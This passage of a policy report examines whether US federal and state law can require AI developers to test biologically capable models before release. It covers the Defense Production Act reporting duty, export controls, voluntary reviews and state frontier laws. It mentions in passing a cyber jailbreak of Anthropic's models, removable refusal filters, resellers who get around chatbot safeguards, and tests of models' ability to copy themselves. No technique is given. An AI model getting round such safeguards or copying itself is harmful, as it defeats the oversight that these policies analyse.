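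Even if outputs are speech, the government can sometimes restrict them. A rule aimed at particular subject matter, such as pathogen instructions, would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even peaceful training, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. The comparison helps the government but is inexact, because that ban covered help to named organisations and a chatbot developer usually does not know which users are dangerous.

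Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* finds little merit in the free speech objections to SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety. It was written by people who disagreed about whether the bill was good policy. A March 2026 ruling also suggests that some duties on developers are fairly safe from such objections. Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports that a federal judge rejected xAI's claim against a state law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. He treated the summaries as commercial information that helps customers choose. The ruling was preliminary and did not concern weapons, but a rule requiring developers to disclose whether they had trained on dangerous pathogen data would be rather similar.

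The Constitution seems a much greater obstacle to making biology secret than to requiring developers to test their models. Scientists could still publish under a testing requirement, and developers would mostly object to the delay and cost unless the government went on to block a release.

### Grading pathogen data

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would control some of the data used to train biological AI models without making the whole subject secret. One of the most developed, published in *Science* in February 2026, would sort pathogen data into five biosecurity data levels, similar to the biosafety levels that laboratories already use. Most biological data would remain open. The strictest levels would cover a small amount of new data linking changes in a virus's genes to dangerous traits, such as spreading more easily between people. Approved researchers could still use those data under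 secure conditions.

Restricting data could limit what AI design tools can do because they learn only from the examples they are given. Genetic sequences are plentiful, but careful measurements of how each genetic change affects a dangerous virus are scarce and expensive. If laboratories keep the most sensitive new measurements out of public databases, a developer may be unable to build certain abilities into an open-weight model. That limit would be more durable than a refusal filter, which a user can remove.

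There is already some evidence against relying too heavily on graded access. Researchers could retrain Evo 2 on human viruses because the sequences were available, and no government can now recall them. Graded access would therefore work best on unpublished measurements, and only if the main foreign laboratories and databases adopted similar rules.

Public health researchers have a strong reason to worry about any restriction. In January 2020, scientists used the published genome of the COVID-19 virus to begin designing vaccines within days. Health officials also need to know which mutations to look for, and the laboratory that first sees a dangerous change may be in a poor country, where staff would wait months for approval from Washington. Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can spot an error. If secrecy delayed a vaccine during a pandemic, it could cause more deaths than it prevented.

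Supporters of graded access can reply that outbreak sequences would stay open, since their proposal concerns experimental results that few clinicians use. They can also point to patient records, which researchers study every day without posting them online. This is a good answer for routine surveillance, but it is weaker in an emergency, when a restricted experiment may explain why a wild virus is spreading. A workable system would therefore need a fast way to release data and someone with the authority to do it, arrangements that proved hard to improvise during the bird flu dispute.

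Graded access is a better match for biology than born secrecy. Physical controls on plutonium and enriched uranium back up nuclear secrecy, so a leaked design is not enough to build a bomb. Many biological materials and machines are ordinary laboratory supplies, which makes dangerous biological knowledge more worth protecting. But thousands of legitimate laboratories generate and need that knowledge, and a broad secret shared among them would not last long.

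### Secrecy law and the five tests

The last column describes graded data access as its supporters propose it, assuming that Congress made it binding on everyone who holds the data.

| Test for a mandate | Restricted Data | Ordinary classification | Graded access to pathogen data, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the AI model itself | Possibly, if its weights or answers contain nuclear secrets; never for biology | Only if the government owns or controls the model | No: it would cover training data |
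| Binds private developers without federal money or exports | Yes, for nuclear information | No: it covers the government's own information | Yes, if they held or wanted restricted data |
| Takes effect because of a model's biological capability | No: it depends on nuclear subject matter | No: it depends on an official's decision about information | No: it would depend on how dangerous the data are |
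| Requires testing or safeguards before a model's release | No: a court can stop a disclosure, but developers need not look for secrets | No | No, though developers using the data would have to secure them |
| Gives a named agency enforcement powers with penalties | Yes: the Energy Department decides what stays secret, and the Justice Department can prosecute or seek an injunction | Yes, mainly against people with authorised access | It would depend on the statute |

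If Congress copied the Atomic Energy Act and replaced "atomic weapons" with "biological weapons", the new law would not require AI developers to test their models. A developer that never tested what information its model could provide could more easily claim it had no reason to believe anyone would misuse the answers. A useful biological statute would have to reverse this incentive not to test by making testing mandatory.

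## What did presidents ask of AI developers under emergency and industrial powers?

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies building the largest AI models to tell the government what their own tests had found about biological weapons. He used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about military supply, and set a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological data. This order came closer to a federal mandate than any other presidential order, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since then the White House has asked developers as a group only for voluntary cooperation.

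### The power to demand information

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that the president could get what the armed forces needed from private industry. The Act is best known for letting the president make companies fill government orders before those of other customers. Section 705, which is less familiar, lets the government demand reports, inspect records and visit premises to get the information it needs to administer the Act. The Commerce Department uses this power to survey industries that matter to national defence.

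A company that wilfully refuses to answer commits a crime punishable by at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a leading AI company, but the threat of prison might worry its executives.

Unlike some other federal powers over AI, Section 705 applies even to companies that take no federal money and export nothing. But it only lets officials collect information from a company, not tell it how to make a product safer.

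### What companies had to report

Biden's Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register (2023) published on 1 November, gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. The order applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that could pose serious security risks. They had to report on:

- their training activities and plans, and how they protected training from interference;
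- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful, and any safety measures the company had taken.

NIST was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The order also covered tests related to hacking, online influence and models' ability to copy themselves.

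A company that had run no biological tests therefore had no results to report. The order might have become stricter once NIST finished its guidance, because it then called for results from tests based on that guidance. Commerce could have read this as a duty to run the tests, but the order did not expressly require them.

The order also did not define what result would make a model too dangerous to release. A company could have reported that its model gave novices serious help with a deadly virus and that its safeguards were weak, then released the model the next day without breaking the reporting rule.

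Reporting would still have been useful because officials could have learned of a dangerous model before the public could use it, and Commerce could have responded with an "is informed" letter restricting exports. But, as under nuclear secrecy law, a company that had never run the test could more easily have claimed ignorance.

### The biological threshold

The order set a temporary reporting threshold of more than 10^26 computational operations for training any model, and a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

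The lower figure made sense because a specialised biological model can be powerful in its field with far less training than a leading chatbot. A design tool trained with 2 × 10^24 operations would have been at 20 times the biological threshold but far below the threshold for ECCN 4E091. The reporting duty also had no exception for open-weight models.

This was the only one of these federal rules to single out biological AI models, but its threshold was crude. It could have covered a model trained on harmless plant genes and missed a more dangerous one trained efficiently on a small set of virus data. A developer that mixed biological sequences with a larger amount of ordinary text would have faced only the higher threshold.

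The order's wording may also have left out many of the people who build these tools. It required "companies" to report on their models, but its separate rule on large computing clusters also covered individuals and "other organizations or entities". A university laboratory could have argued that it had to report a large computing cluster but not its model.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

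Commerce ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and then tried to make the reports routine. It released a proposed rule on 9 September, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024). The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have added the reports to Commerce's existing regulations on industrial surveys.

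Under the Commerce Department's proposal, companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Commerce would then have sent them questions. The proposal applied to "covered U.S. persons", according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. That term sounds broad enough to include a university.

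But Akin Gump describes only one threshold for models, at 10^26 operations, and no lower one for biological data. The order's own thresholds applied only until Commerce set permanent conditions, so if Commerce had adopted the rule as Akin Gump describes it, the system would have still covered the largest chatbots but dropped nearly all specialised biological models.

Critics objected to the legal basis as well as the details. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, pointed out that Biden had used a Cold War defence law for an order that also dealt with discrimination and lost jobs. On this view, he was stretching a law about supplying the armed forces into a general power to supervise AI. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing power as the test for who had to report.

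To answer the legal objection, the order described the reports as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence. That purpose is a reasonable basis for asking developers whether a foreign spy could steal a model the armed forces might use, but a weaker one for asking whether a chatbot could help a terrorist grow a virus, which has little to do with military supply. The Commerce Department could reply that the armed forces cannot rely on a model without knowing its dangers. Even if a court had accepted that argument, it would have upheld only a duty to answer questions. Requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model would have needed a much broader reading of the Act.

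No court had to decide the question, because Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Commerce never finalized the proposed rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148.

The Defense Production Act is still in force. Trump's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (White House, 2026) changed who exercises some of the act's powers. A future president could use the act to order AI companies to report again, and the next president could cancel that order just as quickly.

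### Who was supposed to test for what

Biden had also divided the work of testing models among federal agencies. His *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), signed on 24 October, made Commerce the main contact for AI companies. The Center for Health Security (2024) notes that Commerce was to arrange voluntary tests of models before their release, including assessments of biosecurity risks.

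| Threat | Agency the 2024 memorandum made responsible |
|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, through the National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Chemical and biological | Department of Homeland Security, working with other agencies |
| Cyber | National Security Agency |

Lawfare describes this division of labour, and the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* adds that the department would help coordinate assessments of chemical and biological threats. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, had 180 days to pursue tests of at least two leading models before their release. According to Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security and Trustworthiness*, the tests depended on companies' cooperation and were to cover whether a model could speed up the development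 of biological weapons.

The memorandum outlasted the 2023 order by more than 16 months. Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster. It requires testing methods for the systems those agencies use, but its public text does not mention biological weapons or assign any agency to test commercial models for them. It called for a classified annex, which might do either.

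Agencies can still test models without the old memorandum, and the Energy Department's nuclear work with Anthropic began before Biden signed it. But there is no longer the public instruction that made a particular department responsible for ensuring the biological tests were done.

### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department's testing of AI models depends on agreements with their developers. In August 2024, its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the results or include every leading company.

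A developer might agree to be tested because it wants expert help, a good reputation or government business. It can also refuse, and the testers have no power to stop a release if they dislike what they find.

The testing body has struggled as well. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices.

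Some people hope the closer connection will bring the centre more money and influence. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Both could happen, and outsiders would have trouble telling because the centre no longer publishes.

### The June 2026 order

Trump's order on advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026), told agencies to create a classified way of measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses these measurements to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

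An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The dispute over the number of days suggests that companies expected to feel bound by it, even though the order left them free to refuse.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials cannot use the section to create such a requirement, but the clause does not stop them from requiring a licence under other laws. Ten days later, Commerce used export law to demand a licence from Anthropic.

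The order does not mention biology. A model that was outstanding at virology but mediocre at hacking, however dangerous, would not meet the order's test.

The voluntary scheme might be broader, but the White House has kept its details private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that officials had finished the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) added that the companies at a White House meeting had agreed to it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

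People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials could therefore decide that a biological danger counts as a national security risk. During the review, the developer has to limit its employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who uses it.

The same sources said the framework leaves out open models. This is a large omission for biology, because many design tools are open and a review would help only if it came before publication.

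### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

Unlike the June order, the accord names biosecurity. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, in which each company undertakes to:

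- monitor its models' capabilities during training and deployment, in areas that include biosecurity and chemical threats;
- have an internal team check that the controls work;
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the process.

A company that did all this conscientiously would probably be safer than one that only sent Commerce a quarterly report. But the accord does not define what a model must be unable to do, or require a company to hold back a model that fails an audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company could therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on the tests.

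Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing. The academic groups that make many biological design tools did not sign it either.

The accord could still have indirect legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that such commitments may shape what courts and others consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If a company ignored its promises and someone misused its model, a lawyer for anyone injured would cite the accord. The accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law.

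### After the accord

The White House has since added people and studies but imposed no new duties on developers. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force has 120 days to deliver a report on risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so the report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

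The force is also considering whether existing liability laws could hold AI companies to account, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). One of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, runs the Federal Trade Commission, which has been investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices since a series of hacking incidents. The commission could eventually punish a company for misleading customers about its biological safeguards, but would have difficulty punishing one that admitted having none.

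Another order of 29 September, Executive Order 14434, told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter found that it imposes no requirements on private parties. The order gave a White House adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition, which could change the reach of later laws if Congress adopted it.

### Could emergency economic powers do more?

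The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, once the president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat. Its penalties are harsher than those of the Defense Production Act and include long prison sentences.

Biden also used this Act in his 2023 order, relying on an emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large models that might help with cyberattacks. Unlike the reporting duty for developers, the cloud provision had no biological threshold.

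A president could rely on an existing national emergency to address biological weapons. President Clinton declared it in 1994 over the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and his successors have repeatedly renewed it.

The harder problem is that the president may not use the Act to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. Congress wrote this exemption to protect the exchange of ideas. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on it when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Legion LegalTech made a similar argument about Anthropic's models in its abandoned lawsuit.

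A chatbot's written answers look very much like informational materials. It is less clear whether model weights qualify, just as it is less clear whether the First Amendment protects them. The exemption does not cover exports that other laws already control to prevent the spread of weapons, so a president could probably still act against the transfer of controlled technology for producing a pathogen. But the Commerce Department can already restrict such transfers under its ordinary export rules.

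The Act would be more useful against particular foreigners. For example, the government might forbid Americans to do business with a foreign reseller that helps weapons scientists get around a chatbot's safeguards. The Act would be a poor basis for regulating an American developer's sales to American customers, since those sales usually involve no foreign interest. The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against emergency tariffs also makes a broad reading of the Act riskier.

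### The reporting duty and the five tests

The 2023 reporting duty clearly met three of the five tests because it covered AI models, bound private companies inside the United States and had a named agency backed by penalties. It partly met the test on biological capability, because it had a separate threshold for biological data, and it failed the test on safety before release. A president could restore the duty by executive order, but section 705 only authorises collecting information, so it would not support a rule requiring companies to fix the problems they reported.

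| Test for a mandate | 2023 reporting duty | June 2026 order | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the AI model itself | Yes | Yes, but reportedly only closed models | Yes |
| Binds private developers without federal money or exports | Yes, if they were companies above the thresholds | No: taking part is voluntary | No: six companies made a promise |
| Takes effect because of a model's biological capability | Partly: it used biological training data and computing power as stand-ins | No: its benchmark measures cyber capability | No: it applies to frontier models generally, though companies must monitor biosecurity |
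| Requires testing or safeguards before a model's release | No: companies had to report test results and safety measures | No: developers may offer access for review | No: it promises controls and audits, but nothing compels them |
| Gives a named agency enforcement powers with penalties | Yes: Commerce, under the Defense Production Act | No | No |

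## What would these laws require of a company about to release a biologically capable model?

As federal law stood in early December 2026, a company could release a model that gives serious help with a biological weapon without first testing it or adding safeguards. California law requires more, but only of the largest developers. The four invented cases below show when each duty under the federal powers begins for American developers and an American customer.

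### A large developer offering a hosted chatbot

Suppose a company with billions of dollars in revenue has trained a chatbot using 3 × 10^26 operations. It keeps the weights private, takes no federal research money and plans to sell access worldwide. Its staff suspect the model can help a novice with parts of making a dangerous virus.

Before release, no federal rule requires the company to investigate, report or act on a suspicion that its model is biologically capable. The company may offer the model for voluntary federal review. If it signed the White House accord, it has promised to monitor biosecurity risks, but there is no set penalty for breaking that promise. It needs a federal registration only if its staff plan to test the model's advice on a listed virus. Anyone who knowingly possesses a listed virus without a registration can face up to five years in prison.

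Under export law, a company may need a licence if its chatbot gives a foreign user unpublished, controlled technology, but it needs none to give the same answer to an American user in the United States. The Export Control Reform Act allows a civil fine of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation is a crime. No court has decided whether a chatbot's answer is an export, so the size of the company's legal risk is uncertain.

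The company has a firmer duty if its employees read a flagged conversation and realise the user is building a weapon. It must then stop helping, wherever the user lives, or risk export penalties and perhaps prosecution under the criminal weapons ban, which carries up to life imprisonment. The Commerce Department could also restrict foreign access by letter, as it did in June 2026, but only after officials had noticed a problem.

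### A start-up publishing a design tool

Suppose a ten-person start-up funded by venture capital has trained a biological design tool on viral proteins, using 2 × 10^24 operations, and plans to post the weights online.

The start-up has no federal duty to test the tool before releasing it. Emailing the weights to a partner abroad before they are public would be an export, and would need a licence if the file contained listed technology, if the partner or destination were restricted, or if the start-up knew of a weapons purpose. Once the weights are public, the exclusion for published software generally removes that control. Commerce could try to stop publication with a letter, though this use of its power is untested. It would first have to learn of the tool, and the start-up need not tell anyone.

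The company would break these laws only through some act beyond releasing the model, such as giving technical support to a user it knew was making a weapon. The laws set no rule for the release itself, which is where one is most needed. Rivera (2025) argues in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, that the most robust protections for an open model are probably those a developer applies before release.

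### A university laboratory with federal money

A university laboratory building the same tool with a federal grant has more paperwork, because the lead scientist must complete the July 2026 policy's written self-assessment before applying for the grant. Purely computational work will normally pass. If the certification is false, the university could lose its federal life sciences funding, and the government can recover three times its losses under the False Claims Act.

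None of this requires the laboratory to test the finished tool, and it may publish the weights on the same terms as the start-up. Rivera had recommended instead that the White House define a narrow class of computational pathogen research and require a review both before funding and before release.

The White House's lighter approach can be defended. Rivera notes that academic groups could not afford to host their tools and control who uses them, which is the usual alternative to open release. He thinks such controls are probably wrong for current tools, partly because security experts have not specified which threats developers should guard against. But he expects that new tools may soon deserve stricter handling, and the policy sets no criteria for when funding agencies should require it.

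If the laboratory wants to build one of the viruses it has designed, the experiment may then be subject to the ban or a review. In early December 2026, the 2025 funding suspension also still applied.

### A customer who turns a design into material

Finally, a biologist downloads the published tool, uses it to alter a virus and decides to make the altered virus. The first legal duty may arise when the biologist orders DNA. Once the requirement to use a certified supplier takes effect, it will apply to biologists with federal life sciences funding, and the penalty for breaking it will be loss of funding. A privately funded biologist may use a supplier that does no screening.

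The biologist must register before possessing the DNA if it can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but not if the virus is unlisted. If the biologist fails to register, the governing statute allows, besides the criminal penalty, civil fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation.

Purpose matters under all of these laws. The criminal weapons ban applies to anyone who sets out to make a weapon, and possessing an agent without a peaceful justification can bring ten years in prison. But a privately funded biologist working with an unlisted virus for an honest purpose could make something very dangerous without needing permission under any of them.

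Screening might still catch the order, but Rivera warns that screening tools need to recognise AI-generated sequences that don't resemble known threats. A sufficiently new design could go undetected by the supplier's software and fall outside the select agent list. The company or university that published the tool has no duty at any of these stages.

### The federal powers compared

The table applies the five tests for a mandate to the main federal powers. It includes two rules no longer in force, because both dealt with models directly.

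| Power | Covers the model itself | Binds private developers without federal money or exports | Biological capability triggers it | Requires testing or safeguards before release | Named agency can penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select Agent Program | Not met: organisms and toxins | Met: anyone holding listed material | Not met: danger of the agent | Not met: no duty on models | Met: HHS and Agriculture |
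| Criminal weapons ban | Not met: people's conduct | Met: everyone | Not met: conduct and purpose | Not met: no testing duty | Met: Justice Department |
| Research policy, July 2026 | Not met: computational work largely exempt | Not met: funding recipients | Not met: likely result of an experiment | Not met: reviews experiments | Met: funding agencies, against recipients |
| DNA screening policy, November 2026 | Not met: DNA, RNA and machines | Not met: funding recipients | Not met: buyer's funding | Not met: screens orders | Met: funding agencies, against recipients |
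| Control list and deemed exports | Partly met: some answers may count | Not met: needs an export | Not met: information, destination and nationality | Not met: licence only | Met: Commerce |
| Weapons end-use and U.S.-person rules | Partly met: private models and services | Partly met: needs knowledge or a notice | Not met: intended use | Not met: no testing duty | Met: Commerce |
| "Is informed" letter, June 2026 | Met: named two models, though untested in court | Not met: foreign access to one company's models | Not met: cyber concern | Not met: came after release | Met: Commerce |
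| ECCN 4E091 (deleted) | Met: large closed models' weights | Not met: needed an export | Not met: computing power | Not met: secure storage abroad | Met: Commerce, which never enforced it |
| Nuclear secrecy law | Partly met: perhaps, for nuclear secrets | Met: for nuclear information | Not met: nuclear subject matter | Not met: no duty to look for secrets | Met: Energy and Justice |
| 2023 reporting duty (revoked) | Met: models above thresholds | Met: companies above thresholds | Partly met: biological data and computing power | Not met: reports only | Met: Commerce |
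| June 2026 voluntary review | Met: reportedly closed models only | Not met: voluntary | Not met: cyber capability | Not met: developers may decline | Not met: no penalty |
| Emergency economic powers | Partly met: informational materials exempt | Not met: needs a foreign interest | Not met: foreign threat | Not met: restricts transactions | Partly met: heavy penalties, but no order on models in force |

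Not one of these powers meets the test on safety before release. The revoked reporting duty came closest overall.

### How California makes a company keep its own policy

In practice, the large developer in the first case would look to its own safety policy. Such policies already cover biology. For example, the Congressional Research Service describes a framework OpenAI published in May 2026 for assessing and reducing several kinds of risk, including biological ones. These policies begin as voluntary commitments, but California has made them a legal obligation for the largest companies.

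California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", defined as developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Qualifying incidents include those in which a model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition leaves out information already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than this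 general kind of AI model. As with export controls, that exception could exclude some of the help a novice gets from a clear account of published science.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, assesses models against them and reduces catastrophic risks. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

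Under SB 53, California can therefore sue the first company if it skips biological tests that it promised in its framework. But the company chooses the threshold, and the act gives the state no power to block a release on the ground that the threshold is too high. A company can also loosen its framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. The act would have allowed Anthropic to reword its CB-2 threshold on those terms.

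The $1 million fine is small for companies of this size, at less than 0.2% of the revenue that makes a developer "large". Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. Its size thresholds match California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the two laws require the same frameworks and transparency reports, and that they share a definition of catastrophic risk, so New York's also names biological weapons.

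The differences are mostly in supervision. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. That office can write further reporting rules. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and contacts. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act exempts academic AI research at accredited universities in the state.

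Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The enacted definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* again names biological weapons and uses the same casualty and damage figures. Filing duties and whistleblower protections begin in January 2027, and large developers must have a framework and an independent audit from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

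The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill, uses California's size thresholds and New York's maximum penalties. It requires an annual audit by a firm with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. The audit is a useful check on a company that ignores its framework, but the auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

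Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard because leading developers operate in all three states and nationwide. That may be true for chatbots, but the laws don't cover the start-up's design tool or the university's tool, because both used too little computing power and neither is a general-purpose model. The laws don't cover the customer either, because the customer is not a developer. California's legislature acknowledged part of this gap when it found that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Rivera goes further and calls computing thresholds a poor proxy for risk.

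### Federal attempts to override the states

No federal statute had overridden these laws by early December 2026. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law and that people were still debating preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Preemption would matter immediately in California because, under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

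Congress came closest to overriding state AI laws generally in 2025, when a budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on them. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

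The Federal Trade Commission has also argued, in a proposed policy statement, that federal law impliedly preempts some conflicting state rules, such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the commission was seeking comments and that EPIC, a privacy group, denies that the commission can override state AI laws. An executive order or a policy statement cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the three frontier laws stand unless Congress or a court displaces them.

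Federal pressure can still affect what states do. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill with size thresholds like California's. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would set a federal minimum and leave more protective state laws in force.

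Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It also reports that Democrats won control of both chambers in November, which improves the prospects for Trahan's approach. Technology companies still want a single national standard, and Keith quotes their main trade group's concern that states could define AI products differently. That objection is weak here because these laws' definitions are nearly identical. The FRONTIER Act as introduced covers only developers training models above 10^26 operations, so it too would let the start-up and the university laboratory publish their tool untested.

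## Why did none of these powers become a mandate?

Congress never wrote a mandate, and the officials who might have created a partial one under older laws used those laws for other purposes. That is only part of the explanation, because officials readily interpreted the same laws broadly when they were worried about hacking, and members of both parties introduced bills on AI models. Six plausible explanations each fit part of the record. Some people also think the lack of a mandate was the right result.

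### Old statutes and how far they stretch

The simplest explanation is that Congress wrote the existing laws for pathogens, borders, grants and nuclear secrets, not for software that can coach a novice in virology. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, makes a version of this argument in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. He says that without a proper statute the government can regulate AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions".

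The June 2026 order against Anthropic was one of these contortions. According to Rasser, Commerce sent its letter after a 24-hour scramble. If Commerce could act that fast over a cyber jailbreak, the wording of the statutes cannot be the only reason it took no comparable action on biology.

No reading of export law lets Commerce tell a company what to test before it sells a model to Americans, but the leading developers also sell abroad, which gave Commerce an indirect route. ECCN 4E091 let some companies send model weights overseas without a licence if they stored the weights under prescribed security conditions. Commerce could have written a similar exception for developers that had tested their models for biological risks. Most developers would probably have tested the one model they sold everywhere, so Americans would have benefited too.

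Such a rule would have missed open-weight models and companies that sold only in the United States, and a court might have thought it stretched the statute too far. Commerce never proposed one, which suggests that officials' priorities mattered as well as the statutes.

### What the courts would now allow

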